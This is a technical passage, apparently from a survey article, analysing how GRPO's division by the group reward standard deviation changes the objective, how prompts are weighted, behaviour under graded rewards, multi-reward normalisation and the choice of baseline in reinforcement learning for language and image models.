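Suppose $k$ of a group's $G$ answers are right, with at least one right and one wrong. The variance of the rewards is $\sigma^2 = k(G-k)/G^2$. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the right answers, which is the direction that makes them more probable, and let $\bar{s}_-$ be the same average over the wrong ones. After subtraction, each right answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/G$ and each wrong one $-k/G$. The update is therefore

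$$\frac{1}{G}\left[k \cdot \frac{G-k}{G}\,\bar{s}_+ - (G-k)\cdot\frac{k}{G}\,\bar{s}_-\right] = \sigma^2\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

Dividing every advantage by $\sigma$ turns this into $\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$, which changes only the length, not the direction. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds exactly for any model and group size, provided the answers come from the current policy and the KL penalty is left out. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already given the same two weights in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

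With eight answers, the numbers are as follows.

| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer, without → with division | Advantage of a wrong answer, without → with division | Length factor, $\sigma^2$ → $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 → 2.65 | −0.125 → −0.38 | 0.109 → 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.75 → 1.73 | −0.25 → −0.58 | 0.188 → 0.433 |
| 4 | 0.5 → 1 | −0.5 → −1 | 0.25 → 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 → 0.38 | −0.875 → −2.65 | 0.109 → 0.331 |

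In a group of eight, a single right answer gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of four right answers gets 1. Dividing by the group's spread doubles the update from an evenly split group and triples the update from a group with one right answer. So if all eight answers are bad and the checker wrongly passes one, that answer gets the highest advantage possible in a group of that size.

### From pass rates to arcsines

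In a large group, the mean is close to the pass rate $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtraction alone gives an average update of $\nabla_\theta\, p$, the gradient of the pass rate. With the division, the average update is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big],$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts in place of the average of $p$, as both Thrampoulidis and colleagues and Davis and Recht showed in October 2025.

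The slope of this function is the credit for a small gain in pass rate. It is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% and 10 at 1%, and it rises in the same way towards 100%. Going from 1% to 2% gets about as much credit as going from 50% to 54%. Statisticians have long used the arcsine to even out sampling noise. The standard error of a pass rate measured from $n$ answers is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which depends on $p$, but after the transform it is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ at most pass rates.

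Groups are small in practice, which greatly weakens the effect. Davis and Recht derive the exact objective for any group size. With eight answers per group, their formula gives slopes of 1.86 at a pass rate of 50%, 2.33 at 10% and 2.61 at 1%, and the slope never exceeds 2.65. At a pass rate of 1%, most groups contain only wrong answers, so they have no reward differences for the division to enlarge.

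Group size can determine whether the objective favors a trade-off between prompts. Suppose a parameter change raises one prompt's pass rate from 1% to 2% and lowers another's from 50% to 48%. Average accuracy falls, but the large-group arcsine objective rises, because the gain adds 0.083 and the loss removes only 0.040. With groups of eight, the gain adds 0.026 and the loss removes 0.037, so the objective falls. Under subtraction alone, group size cannot cause such a reversal.

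Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that raising this constant moves the objective back towards plain accuracy, so a developer can choose an objective between plain accuracy and the one produced by dividing by the standard deviation alone.

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of this division on Big-Math, using a Llama model's recorded pass rates. Without it, prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90% supply 13.9% of the total update. Dividing by the spread raises their share to 24.7% in the large-group limit and lowers the share from prompts between 40% and 60% from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the extreme prompts' share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

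### Do hard prompts count too much or too little?

Published accounts of how the division weights prompts seem to contradict each other. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, says that the division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *Harder Is Better* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) says that GRPO gives hard prompts too little weight, and *MCPO* (2026) similarly finds that prompts of medium difficulty get the most.

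Liu and colleagues compare GRPO with subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its spread, while the other two papers compare prompts with each other under GRPO. Dai and colleagues add up the absolute values of a group's advantages. In a large group where a share $p$ of the answers are right, leaving out the division gives right answers advantages of size $1-p$ and wrong answers advantages of size $p$, so the average size is $2p(1-p)$. With the division, it is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

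| Pass rate | Subtraction only, $2p(1-p)$ | With division, $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Increase from division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 times |
| 25% or 75% | 0.375 | 0.866 | 2.3 times |
| 10% or 90% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 3.3 times |
| 5% or 95% | 0.095 | 0.436 | 4.6 times |
| 1% or 99% | 0.020 | 0.199 | 10 times |

A prompt's total advantage is greatest at a pass rate of 50%, with or without the division. The division narrows the gap between hard prompts and prompts of medium difficulty but does not close it. A prompt with a pass rate of 1% gets 4% of the total advantage of an evenly split prompt without the division, and 20% with it.

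*DisCO* (2025) shows that a factor of $p(1-p)$ remains without the division, and calls that a difficulty bias too. Whether it is a bias depends on the goal. If a prompt's only parameter is the log-odds of a right answer, raising the log-odds by 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points to a pass rate of 50% but only 0.1 points to a pass rate of 1%. A developer who wants the highest average accuracy should give less weight to prompts where the same change raises accuracy less.

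Dai and colleagues divide by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean, so that every mixed group has the same total advantage. For right-or-wrong rewards this deviation is exactly twice the variance, so their method in effect divides by the variance, which Davis and Recht show is close to maximising the log-odds of a right answer. In large groups, a gain in the success rate then gets 25 times as much credit at a success rate of 1% as at 50%, compared with 5 times under GRPO. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, this change raised its average score on six benchmarks from 37.7 to 38.7.

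### The case for dropping the division

Liu and colleagues derive the gradient for maximising average reward, which contains no standard deviation. They acknowledge that normalising advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but say developers usually do it over a whole batch, so every prompt is scaled by the same factor.

Their experiment is weaker evidence than their derivation because it tests two changes at once. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and it also stops dividing each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and Dr. GRPO kept the model's reasoning performance while making its wrong answers much shorter. The shorter answers are more likely to come from removing the length division, because that division reduces the penalty per token as a wrong answer grows,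 which directly encourages long wrong answers.

The comparison by Dai and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because their version of GRPO did not divide by each answer's length. GRPO averaged 37.6 on the six benchmarks and Dr. GRPO averaged 37.4, a negligible difference.

The evidence against the division is stronger when outcomes depend partly on chance, such as whether an experiment will succeed. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of such outcomes. GRPO made them extremely overconfident, while RLOO, PPO (an older method that uses a learned baseline) and GRPO without the division left them well calibrated. Maths problems with fixed answers don't involve this kind of chance, so the result matters most to developers who train models to forecast or to report their own uncertainty.

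Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaled objective to plain accuracy. They also think the choice matters less than it seems, since a model able to solve every prompt would reach the same optimum under all of them. How an objective weights prompts matters when the model cannot solve them all, or when training stops before it does.

### The case for the division as a step size

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division as a way to take larger steps where that is safe. The safe step size along a gradient depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. A long step may overshoot where the curvature is high, so a standard choice is to make the step inversely proportional to the curvature.

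They prove that the curvature of a prompt's pass rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. Pass rates near 0% or 100% therefore have little curvature, so the model can take longer steps on those prompts. Dividing by the variance would match this limit at the start of a step, but the curvature can grow during the step. The proof allows a step that takes a prompt from 1% to about 6%, where the limit on the curvature is almost six times as high. Over the whole range that such a step can cover, the curvature is at most a constant times the standard deviation, which is what GRPO divides by.

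They use this to derive a guarantee on how fast each prompt's gradient shrinks towards zero. GRPO's bound is the bound for subtraction alone, multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO therefore has the better guarantee when that average is below 0.4, which happens when most pass rates are under 20% or over 80%. If every prompt had a pass rate of 50%, the factor would be 1.25 and GRPO's guarantee would be worse. In one training run, the factor soon fell below 1 and ended at 0.47. However, a better bound does not prove faster learning, and a prompt that the model never solves also has a gradient close to zero.

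The theorem also assumes that an update on one prompt never affects another. If that were true, giving a prompt more weight would only speed up its own progress. Liu and colleagues' objection would then hardly apply, because it concerns prompts that compete for the same parameters. Ge and colleagues checked the assumption and found that the gradients of different prompts were almost unrelated at the start of training but overlapped increasingly as training went on.

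They therefore propose a variant, IS-GRPO, whose guarantee holds without the assumption. It picks prompts with a probability proportional to their standard deviation and divides by that standard deviation. On average the two factors cancel, so the expected update points in the direction that raises average accuracy fastest. IS-GRPO thus keeps GRPO's larger steps but has the same goal as Dr. GRPO.

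Their experiments isolate the effect of the division better than those of Liu and colleagues, because they compare methods that share a baseline and optimiser. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For the first 100 steps the division made no difference. By step 300, compared with subtraction alone, it had raised training accuracy by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but did not close. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch did worse than dividing by a separate one for each prompt, so the gain did not come only from larger steps overall.

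With a 7-billion-parameter model, the result depended on the training problems. On a harder set, dividing by each prompt's own spread again did best, in a single run. On a set the model could already mostly solve, three runs showed no clear difference between the three ways of scaling, and IS-GRPO had a small lead. The researchers explain that few prompts were still producing updates and that those prompts had similar spreads, so dividing by each one's spread changed little.

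These results narrow the claim in the 2025 abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division "consistently improves stability and convergence". The evidence now indicates that the division speeds up learning in the middle of training, when prompts differ in difficulty and many remain unsolved. It does not show that the division leads a model trained to completion to make better trade-offs between prompts.

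### Rare successes, last failures or average accuracy

Dividing by the group's spread is one of several ways to decide which improvements get the most credit. The table shows the credit for a small gain at different pass rates, assuming large groups. Only comparisons within a row matter, because changing the learning rate can offset a constant factor applied to the whole row.

| What training maximises | How to do it | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
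|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Subtract the mean only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | Also divide by the standard deviation | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Log-odds of a right answer | Divide by the variance instead | 101 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 101 |
| $\log p$ | Imitate the right answers and ignore the wrong ones | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Multiply GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong answers | 9.9 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
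| Chance that at least one of 8 attempts is right | Weight each prompt by the chance that 7 attempts all fail | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Subtraction alone suits a developer who values every extra right answer equally, such as one building an assistant for many routine questions. GRPO's division by the spread gives extra weight to both rare successes and the removal of the last few failures. Cutting a prompt's failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 adds only 0.9 points to its accuracy, but it raises the arcsine objective as much as going from 50% to 57%. That may be right for calculating drug doses, where the remaining errors are dangerous. With groups of eight, however, the same improvement counts only as much as going from 50% to 51.3%, so a developer who cares about the last failures should not rely on the division to remove them.

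A developer who wants rare successes but has little use for more practice on nearly solved prompts can choose either of the last two rows. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that multiplying GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong answers is equivalent to adding a term that rewards the model for keeping some probability on wrong answers. They suggest this helps the model explore other approaches, which may work on new problems. The last row is suitable if users will sample several answers and can recognise a right one, for example by running tests on code.

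Hard prompts improved faster with the division in Bay and Yearick's simulation, which gave each of 6,000 prompts its own parameter and trained for 150 steps with groups of eight. The hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But no prompt could improve at another's expense, so the simulation can't show what a real model might lose on other prompts. The division also at least doubles every update at a given learning rate, which may account for part of the lead.

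The best weighting may also change during training. In controlled experiments, *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) found that easier prompts gave larger gains early on, while harder prompts helped more once progress had levelled off. Its proposed method shifts weight from easier to harder prompts as training proceeds.

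## Dividing by the group's spread when rewards are graded

When judges or reward models give graded scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change which answers training favours, as well as how much each prompt counts. The division discards the size of the differences between scores, so a group of near-ties produces as large an update as a group with clear winners and losers. It also makes the objective depend on the number of answers in a group.

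### Near-ties and clear wins

If a reward model gives four answers scores of 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704, their standard deviation is 0.00112, so GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same advantages. GRPO adds a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 shrinks the first group's advantages by only 8%.

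After the division, the squares of a group's advantages average 1 unless all its rewards are the same. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is always between 0.33 and 0.5, which limits how much the division can enlarge a difference. Graded scores can have a standard deviation arbitrarily close to zero, so they set no such limit.

Dividing by the spread enlarges small differences in reward, which is useful if they are real, but it also enlarges random error in the scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies the training of language agents, proves that the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. If the spread falls to a tenth and the scoring error stays the same, this minimum becomes 100 times as high. The division also enlarges a reward model's steady preference for some irrelevant feature, which does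 not average out over many groups as random error does.

### Image generators that drifted towards dark pictures

The clearest evidence of harm comes from text-to-image models, which developers also train with GRPO. The model generates several images for a prompt, and a reward model scores each one. The scores are often nearly identical, so dividing by their standard deviation, $\sigma$, turns tiny gaps in score into large advantages. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage".

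They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight images. With the reward model UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, HPSv2, the scores also kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the colours became severely oversaturated. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and its images deteriorated sooner, as the explanation predicts. However, this is weak evidence because it comes from only two reward models, which also differ in which images they prefer.

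Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. The table shows results on two benchmarks that measure how well images match their prompts, the first of which the researchers built.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 61.30 | 62.92 |
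| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a separate pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The fourth row keeps the same reward model, so it isolates the effect of using win rates. Win rates alone added 0.7 points on UniGenBench and changing the judge added another 5.1, so most of the measured gain came from the new judge. Wang and colleagues emphasise that win rates calculated from the old scores already made the darkening much milder. That supports their view that the form of the reward matters, although their evidence is mainly a visual comparison of images.

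### Win rates have a spread too

The method also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so using them does not avoid the division. Suppose eight images score 0.701, 0.702 and so on up to 0.708. Their win rates run in equal steps from 0 to 1. After the division, the scores and the win rates give identical advantages, from −1.53 to +1.53, because converting the scores to win rates only enlarges the differences one step earlier.

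The conversion matters when the scores are unevenly spaced. If one image scores well above seven others with nearly equal scores, using raw scores gives it an advantage of up to 2.65, while using win rates gives it 1.53. This may be why win rates reduced the darkening even though the reward model still preferred the same images.

A judge that has to pick a winner from each pair can also create differences that scoring each image separately would not show. Eight images make 28 pairs, so each image wins 3.5 comparisons on average. No image can win exactly 3.5 without ties, so the win rates can never all be equal and the group always produces an update. Even if the eight images were identical and the judge flipped a coin for every pair, the update would be the usual size.

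Near-ties between images are common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of people's choices between images, and classed 14.2% of comparisons as near-ties even after discarding votes for "no difference". In the median near-tie, people split about 54.5% to 45.5%. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) reports that people rarely give two comparable images exactly the same score, so tests that count every score difference as a preference penalise models for missing differences that are often noise.

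Wang and colleagues tested how well their method resists noise by reversing 10% of the judge's choices at random. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. But random reversals favour no particular kind of image, so this test doesn't show what would happen if the judge consistently preferred darker images in close comparisons.

The training reward can't reveal such a problem either. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that win rates within a group have a constant total, so training cannot raise their average. However, Wang and colleagues also used three image-quality measures that were not part of training, and their method scored best on all three.

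Letting the judge declare ties would deal with near-identical images more directly. If every comparison in a group were a tie, all the win rates would be one half and the group would produce no update.

### Using one spread for the whole batch

Another remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, so that a group of near-ties produces a small update. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, combine this with a second change. They argue that dividing by the group's own standard deviation, $\sigma$, overestimates advantages, because the expected result contains a factor of $1/\sigma$ that the true advantage lacks. If every prompt had the same $\sigma$, this factor would act like a higher learning rate, but near-tied prompts get a much larger factor than the rest.

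Their second change is to raise each answer's distance from the group's mean to a power greater than one, while keeping its sign:

$$A_i = \operatorname{sign}(r_i - \mu)\,|r_i - \mu|^{1+\gamma}.$$

If one group has scores of 0.36, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39 and another has scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, GRPO gives the best image in each group the same advantage. Dividing by a shared standard deviation makes the first advantage 10 times the second, and setting $\gamma = 1$ makes it 100 times the second. The idea is that small differences are more likely to be noise, so their weight should shrink faster than their size.

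On GenEval, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 before training, 0.54 after training with DanceGRPO (a version of GRPO for image models), and 0.67 with the new method. The new method avoided this large loss but barely improved on the untrained model. On a benchmark with long prompts, the new method scored 68.32, above DanceGRPO's 65.72 but below the untrained model's 69.22. Because these comparisons change both the divisor and the power, they don't show how much each contributed.

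### A language model trained on fractions of votes

Language models can face the same problem. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films, books and music by comparing their lists with Reddit users' suggestions. In one version, the reward for each title was the fraction of people replying to the request who had named it.

Suppose 40 people replied, and only one of eight generated lists has a successful title in a given position. The title's reward is 1/40 if one person named it and 1 if all 40 did. After division by the group's spread, the successful list's advantage is 2.65 in both cases, so one person's vote can have the same effect as 40 votes.

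One training run with these fractions diverged. The policy, a Llama model, had a KL divergence from its reference policy that rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But when the researchers controlled the length of the lists, a Qwen model trained without trouble on the same kind of reward. It did about as well as it did with a reward of 1 for any title that somebody had named, and dividing by each group's spread improved results with both rewards. Li and colleagues therefore describe the 40-fold enlargement as a worst case.

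### Group size changes the objective

In a group of two, dividing by the spread leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Vojnovic and Yun show that training then maximises the chance of beating an answer from the previous policy, as in Nash learning. With very large groups, training maximises the average reward divided by the standard deviation of the previous policy's rewards.

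These two objectives can favour different answers. Suppose a steady answer always scores 1 point, and a risky answer scores 10 points 20% of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky answer averages 2 points, but the steady one beats it 80% of the time. Groups of two therefore favour the steady answer, while very large groups favour the risky one.

Each update divides the advantages of both answers by the same standard deviation, which comes from the previous policy's whole mixture of answers and is treated as fixed. The answer with the higher average reward therefore wins. This division doesn't penalise risk the way a ratio of average to standard deviation does in finance. If training maximised each answer's own ratio, the steady answer would win, because its reward never varies.

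A group may have to be quite large before the preference changes. If the policy gives the steady and risky answers equally often, their average advantages are equal in size and opposite in sign.

| Answers per group | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady answer, with division | +0.30 | +0.37 | +0.22 | +0.01 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Steady answer, subtraction only | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.44 | −0.47 | −0.48 | −0.50 |

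With the division, training still favours the steady answer in groups of 8, is almost neutral in groups of 16, and favours the risky answer in groups of 32. The preference for the steady answer is stronger with four answers than with two. This happens because a group without a 10-point reward has a small spread, which gives the steady answer a large advantage over answers worth nothing. When a 10-point reward appears, it increases the spread, which reduces its own advantage.

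Subtraction alone favours the risky answer at every group size, because it follows average reward.

The reversal depends on the same answer receiving different rewards, as happens when the judge is inconsistent or the outcome depends partly on chance. If each answer's reward were fixed, the division could not put a worse answer ahead of a better one, because raising an answer's reward while the rest of its group stays the same never lowers its advantage. The same reasoning applies to broad strategies, such as attempting an ambitious proof that usually fails, because one strategy can produce both good and bad answers.

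Raising deviations to a power, as Sun and colleagues do, introduces a different preference, for gambles with occasional large successes. The risky answer has the same average as one that is always worth 2 points, so subtraction alone favours neither. With $\gamma = 1$ and a mean of 2, the risky answer's average advantage is 0.2 × 64 − 0.8 × 4, or +9.6 before scaling, while the other answer's is zero.

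### Where GRPO settles under its own penalty

Vojnovic and Yun also derive the policy at which GRPO would stop changing. It departs from the usual exponential formula because, at such a policy, the gradient of GRPO's published penalty matches that of the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The settled policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - a(x,y)/\beta},$$

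where $a(x,y)$ is the answer's average advantage in groups sampled from the settled policy itself. When $a/\beta$ is close to zero, this is nearly the same as multiplying by $\exp(a/\beta)$. For bad answers, the probability falls much more slowly than an exponential would. With $\beta = 0.04$, an answer whose average advantage is −1 keeps 1/26 of its reference probability, while multiplying by the exponential would leave less than a billionth.

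Using advantages in place of rewards makes a larger difference. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, each with a fixed reward, and the reference policy gives the better one 10% of the time. The table shows how often the final policy gives the better answer when $\beta = 0.04$, a default value in Hugging Face's training library at the time of the analysis.

| Gap between the two rewards | Usual KL-penalised optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
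|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.2% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57.5% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 96.4% | 99.9% |

When two scores differ by only 0.001, the usual optimum stays close to the reference policy, because the penalty for moving further would outweigh the small gain. GRPO divides by the group's spread, so its result doesn't depend on the size of the gap, and a KL penalty protects much less against tiny, meaningless differences in score.

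Group size affects whether training favours the risky or the steady answer here too. If the reference policy gives them equally often and $\beta = 0.04$, the same analysis implies that training with groups of two settles on a policy that gives the steady answer 97% of the time, while training with very large groups settles on one that gives the risky answer 93% of the time. These are resting points of an idealised process that ignores GRPO's limit on the size of each update, and a real training run may stop well before reaching them. Vojnovic and Yun show that dropping the division and using the ordinary KL penalty brings back a policy of the usual exponential form.

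### Several rewards in one total

Developers often want an answer to satisfy several criteria, such as being correct and using a required format. A common method adds the rewards together and normalises the total, which loses information. Suppose each criterion is worth 1 point and a group has two answers, the first of which meets neither criterion. The totals are (0, 1) if the second answer meets one criterion and (0, 2) if it meets both. After division by the standard deviation, both groups have advantages of (−1, +1), so meeting both criteria gives an answer the same advantage as meeting one.

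*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them up. The first group then keeps advantages of (−1, +1), while the second gets (−2, +2). Finally, dividing by the spread of the whole batch keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards.

Normalising each criterion separately still misses some distinctions. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers receive rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The totals are all 1, so GRPO makes no update. With equal weights, the two sets of normalised rewards also cancel exactly, so the advantages are zero under Liu and colleagues' method too, although they say it would make an update.

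The method also changes how much one criterion counts relative to another. Suppose that, in a group of eight, one answer is correct but too long, six are wrong but short enough, and one is both wrong and too long. The first seven answers each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage, 0.38. Normalising each criterion separately gives the correct answer 0.91 and the short wrong ones 0.20, because dividing by the spread gives more credit for the rarer success. If most answers were correct and few were short, brevity would get the extra credit instead. A developer who deliberately chose equal weights may not want them to vary from group to group.

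Liu and colleagues first tested the method on tool calling, in which a model must call outside software with the right parameters and format. The table gives averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the total | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Subtraction only, on the total | 29.3% | 0% |
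| Separate normalisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Subtraction alone would keep the difference between totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2), yet the model never learned the format. This may be because correctness was worth between −3 and 3 points and format only 0 or 1, so differences in correctness could dominate the updates. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, dividing by the spread enlarges the remaining difference in format. A program checked the format, so this small difference was real, and enlarging it helped.

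On maths problems, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
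| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Separate normalisation beat GRPO in every row, but all the trained models were less accurate on AIME than before training. The length limit still lowered accuracy, but by less than with GRPO. On easier maths benchmarks, separate normalisation was clearly better for the smallest model, and results for the other two were mixed. With three rewards on coding problems, models trained with it passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO, and produced fewer bugs and overlong answers.

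Changing the reward sometimes helped more than changing the normalisation. Cutting the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With separate normalisation, this change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, and 12.3% of its answers exceeded the limit. The model had scored 55.4% before this training. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3%, with 29.2% of answers over the limit.

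## Baselines taken from outside the group

Instead of the group's mean, developers can subtract the average reward of the whole batch, the prompt's past rewards averaged together, a learned prediction of the reward, the past rewards of similar users, or the reward of a fixed reference answer. As long as this baseline does not depend on the sampled answer, subtracting it affects only the noise in training. But several of these methods also rescale the rewards or apply a nonlinear function to them, which can change how much each prompt counts and even which answers rank highest.

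### What each baseline costs in noise

A convenient measure of noise is the average squared advantage. If a prompt's expected reward is $\mu$, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, show that a baseline $b$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(r) + (b-\mu)^2.$$

The variance comes from the answers, and the baseline adds its own squared error. Suppose the model passes 10% of the time on half the prompts and 90% of the time on the rest.

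| Number subtracted | Formula for $b$ | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reward of a reference answer that is always right | $r(x, y_{\text{ref}}) = 1$ | 0.50 |
| Mean of a large batch | average of all rewards in the batch | 0.25 |
| Past mean of a user group with both kinds of prompt | average of the group's past rewards | 0.25 |
| Mean of seven other answers to the prompt | leave-one-out mean | 0.103 |
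| Prompt's own history, wrong by 0.1 | running average for the prompt | 0.10 |
| Exact prediction for each prompt | $V(x) = \mu$ | 0.09 |

This measure ignores how far each answer moves the parameters. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the baseline that minimises noise in the update itself. This baseline weights each reward by the squared length of its answer's gradient, so it can be far from the mean. For example, suppose a policy's only parameter is the log-odds of a right answer, and its pass rate on a prompt is 10%. A baseline of 0.9 removes all the noise, because right and wrong answers then both move the parameter by 0.09. Developers still usually aim for the mean, since finding gradient lengths takes a lot of computation.

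### Whole batches and running histories

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) samples as few as one answer per prompt, subtracts the batch's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Because all prompts share the same divisor, the division doesn't change their relative weight. Differences in difficulty between prompts add noise.

Zeng and colleagues set the baseline to $(1-\lambda)$ times the prompt's leave-one-out mean plus $\lambda$ times the mean of the other prompts. In a large batch, the best $\lambda$ is $v/(v+s)$, where $v$ is the error variance of the leave-one-out mean and $s$ is the variance of pass rates across prompts. With four answers per prompt and the pass rates above, $\lambda$ is 0.16 and the baseline's squared error falls only from 0.030 to 0.025. If the pass rates were 40% and 60%, $\lambda$ would be 0.89 and the error would fall from 0.080 to 0.009.

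A batch can also provide a separate estimate for each prompt. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) weights the other prompts' rewards using pass rates measured before training. In a test on maths problems, these estimates had 69% less squared error than the batch's mean reward. They also had less error than the mean reward of eight answers to the same prompt. Training needs only one new answer per prompt, but the developer must first sample several from the starting model.

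Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a running record of each prompt's successes $\alpha$ and failures $\beta$ (here a count, not the strength of the KL penalty). The advantage is

$$A = r - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},$$

and the record is updated only after the answer has been scored. Before adding each result, the method multiplies both counts by a factor that shrinks as the policy changes, so old results fade. Unlike the history-based correction described earlier, which multiplies advantages, this history is only subtracted. If it lags and still shows a pass rate of 10% when the true rate is 30%, it adds only 0.04 to a variance of 0.21.

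With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the history as a baseline cut the variance of advantages by nearly 50% compared with no baseline. On five maths benchmarks, the method scored 63.8% against GRPO's 60.4% when the model took a majority vote over 32 answers, but average accuracy was almost the same (56.0% against 55.7%).

Xu and Ding also weight prompts differently from GRPO. They sample prompts in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)} + 0.05$, where $\hat p$ is the recorded pass rate, so a prompt with a 50% pass rate comes up 3.7 times as often as one with a 1% pass rate. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards has the opposite effect, giving extra credit for progress on prompts with pass rates near 0% or 100%.

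Training on single answers avoids waiting for the slowest member of a group. In a simulation, Xu and Ding collected 24 answers in 112 seconds instead of 486 by starting 48 and keeping the first 24 to finish. But if a developer discards the slow answers, training can never reinforce them, and the policy learns to favour quick ones. *SPO++* (2026) adapts single-answer training to agents whose tasks finish at different times. It fixes each baseline when the task starts and matches each result to the policy version that produced it.

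### Learned predictions

PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward $r$ from the prompt and the answer so far. If $h_t$ is the text before token $t$, that token's advantage is $r - V(h_t)$, where $V$ is the critic's prediction. This can reduce noise more than a single baseline per prompt, because the prediction changes when a solution starts to go well or badly. However, it requires training another large model, and an inaccurate critic adds noise.

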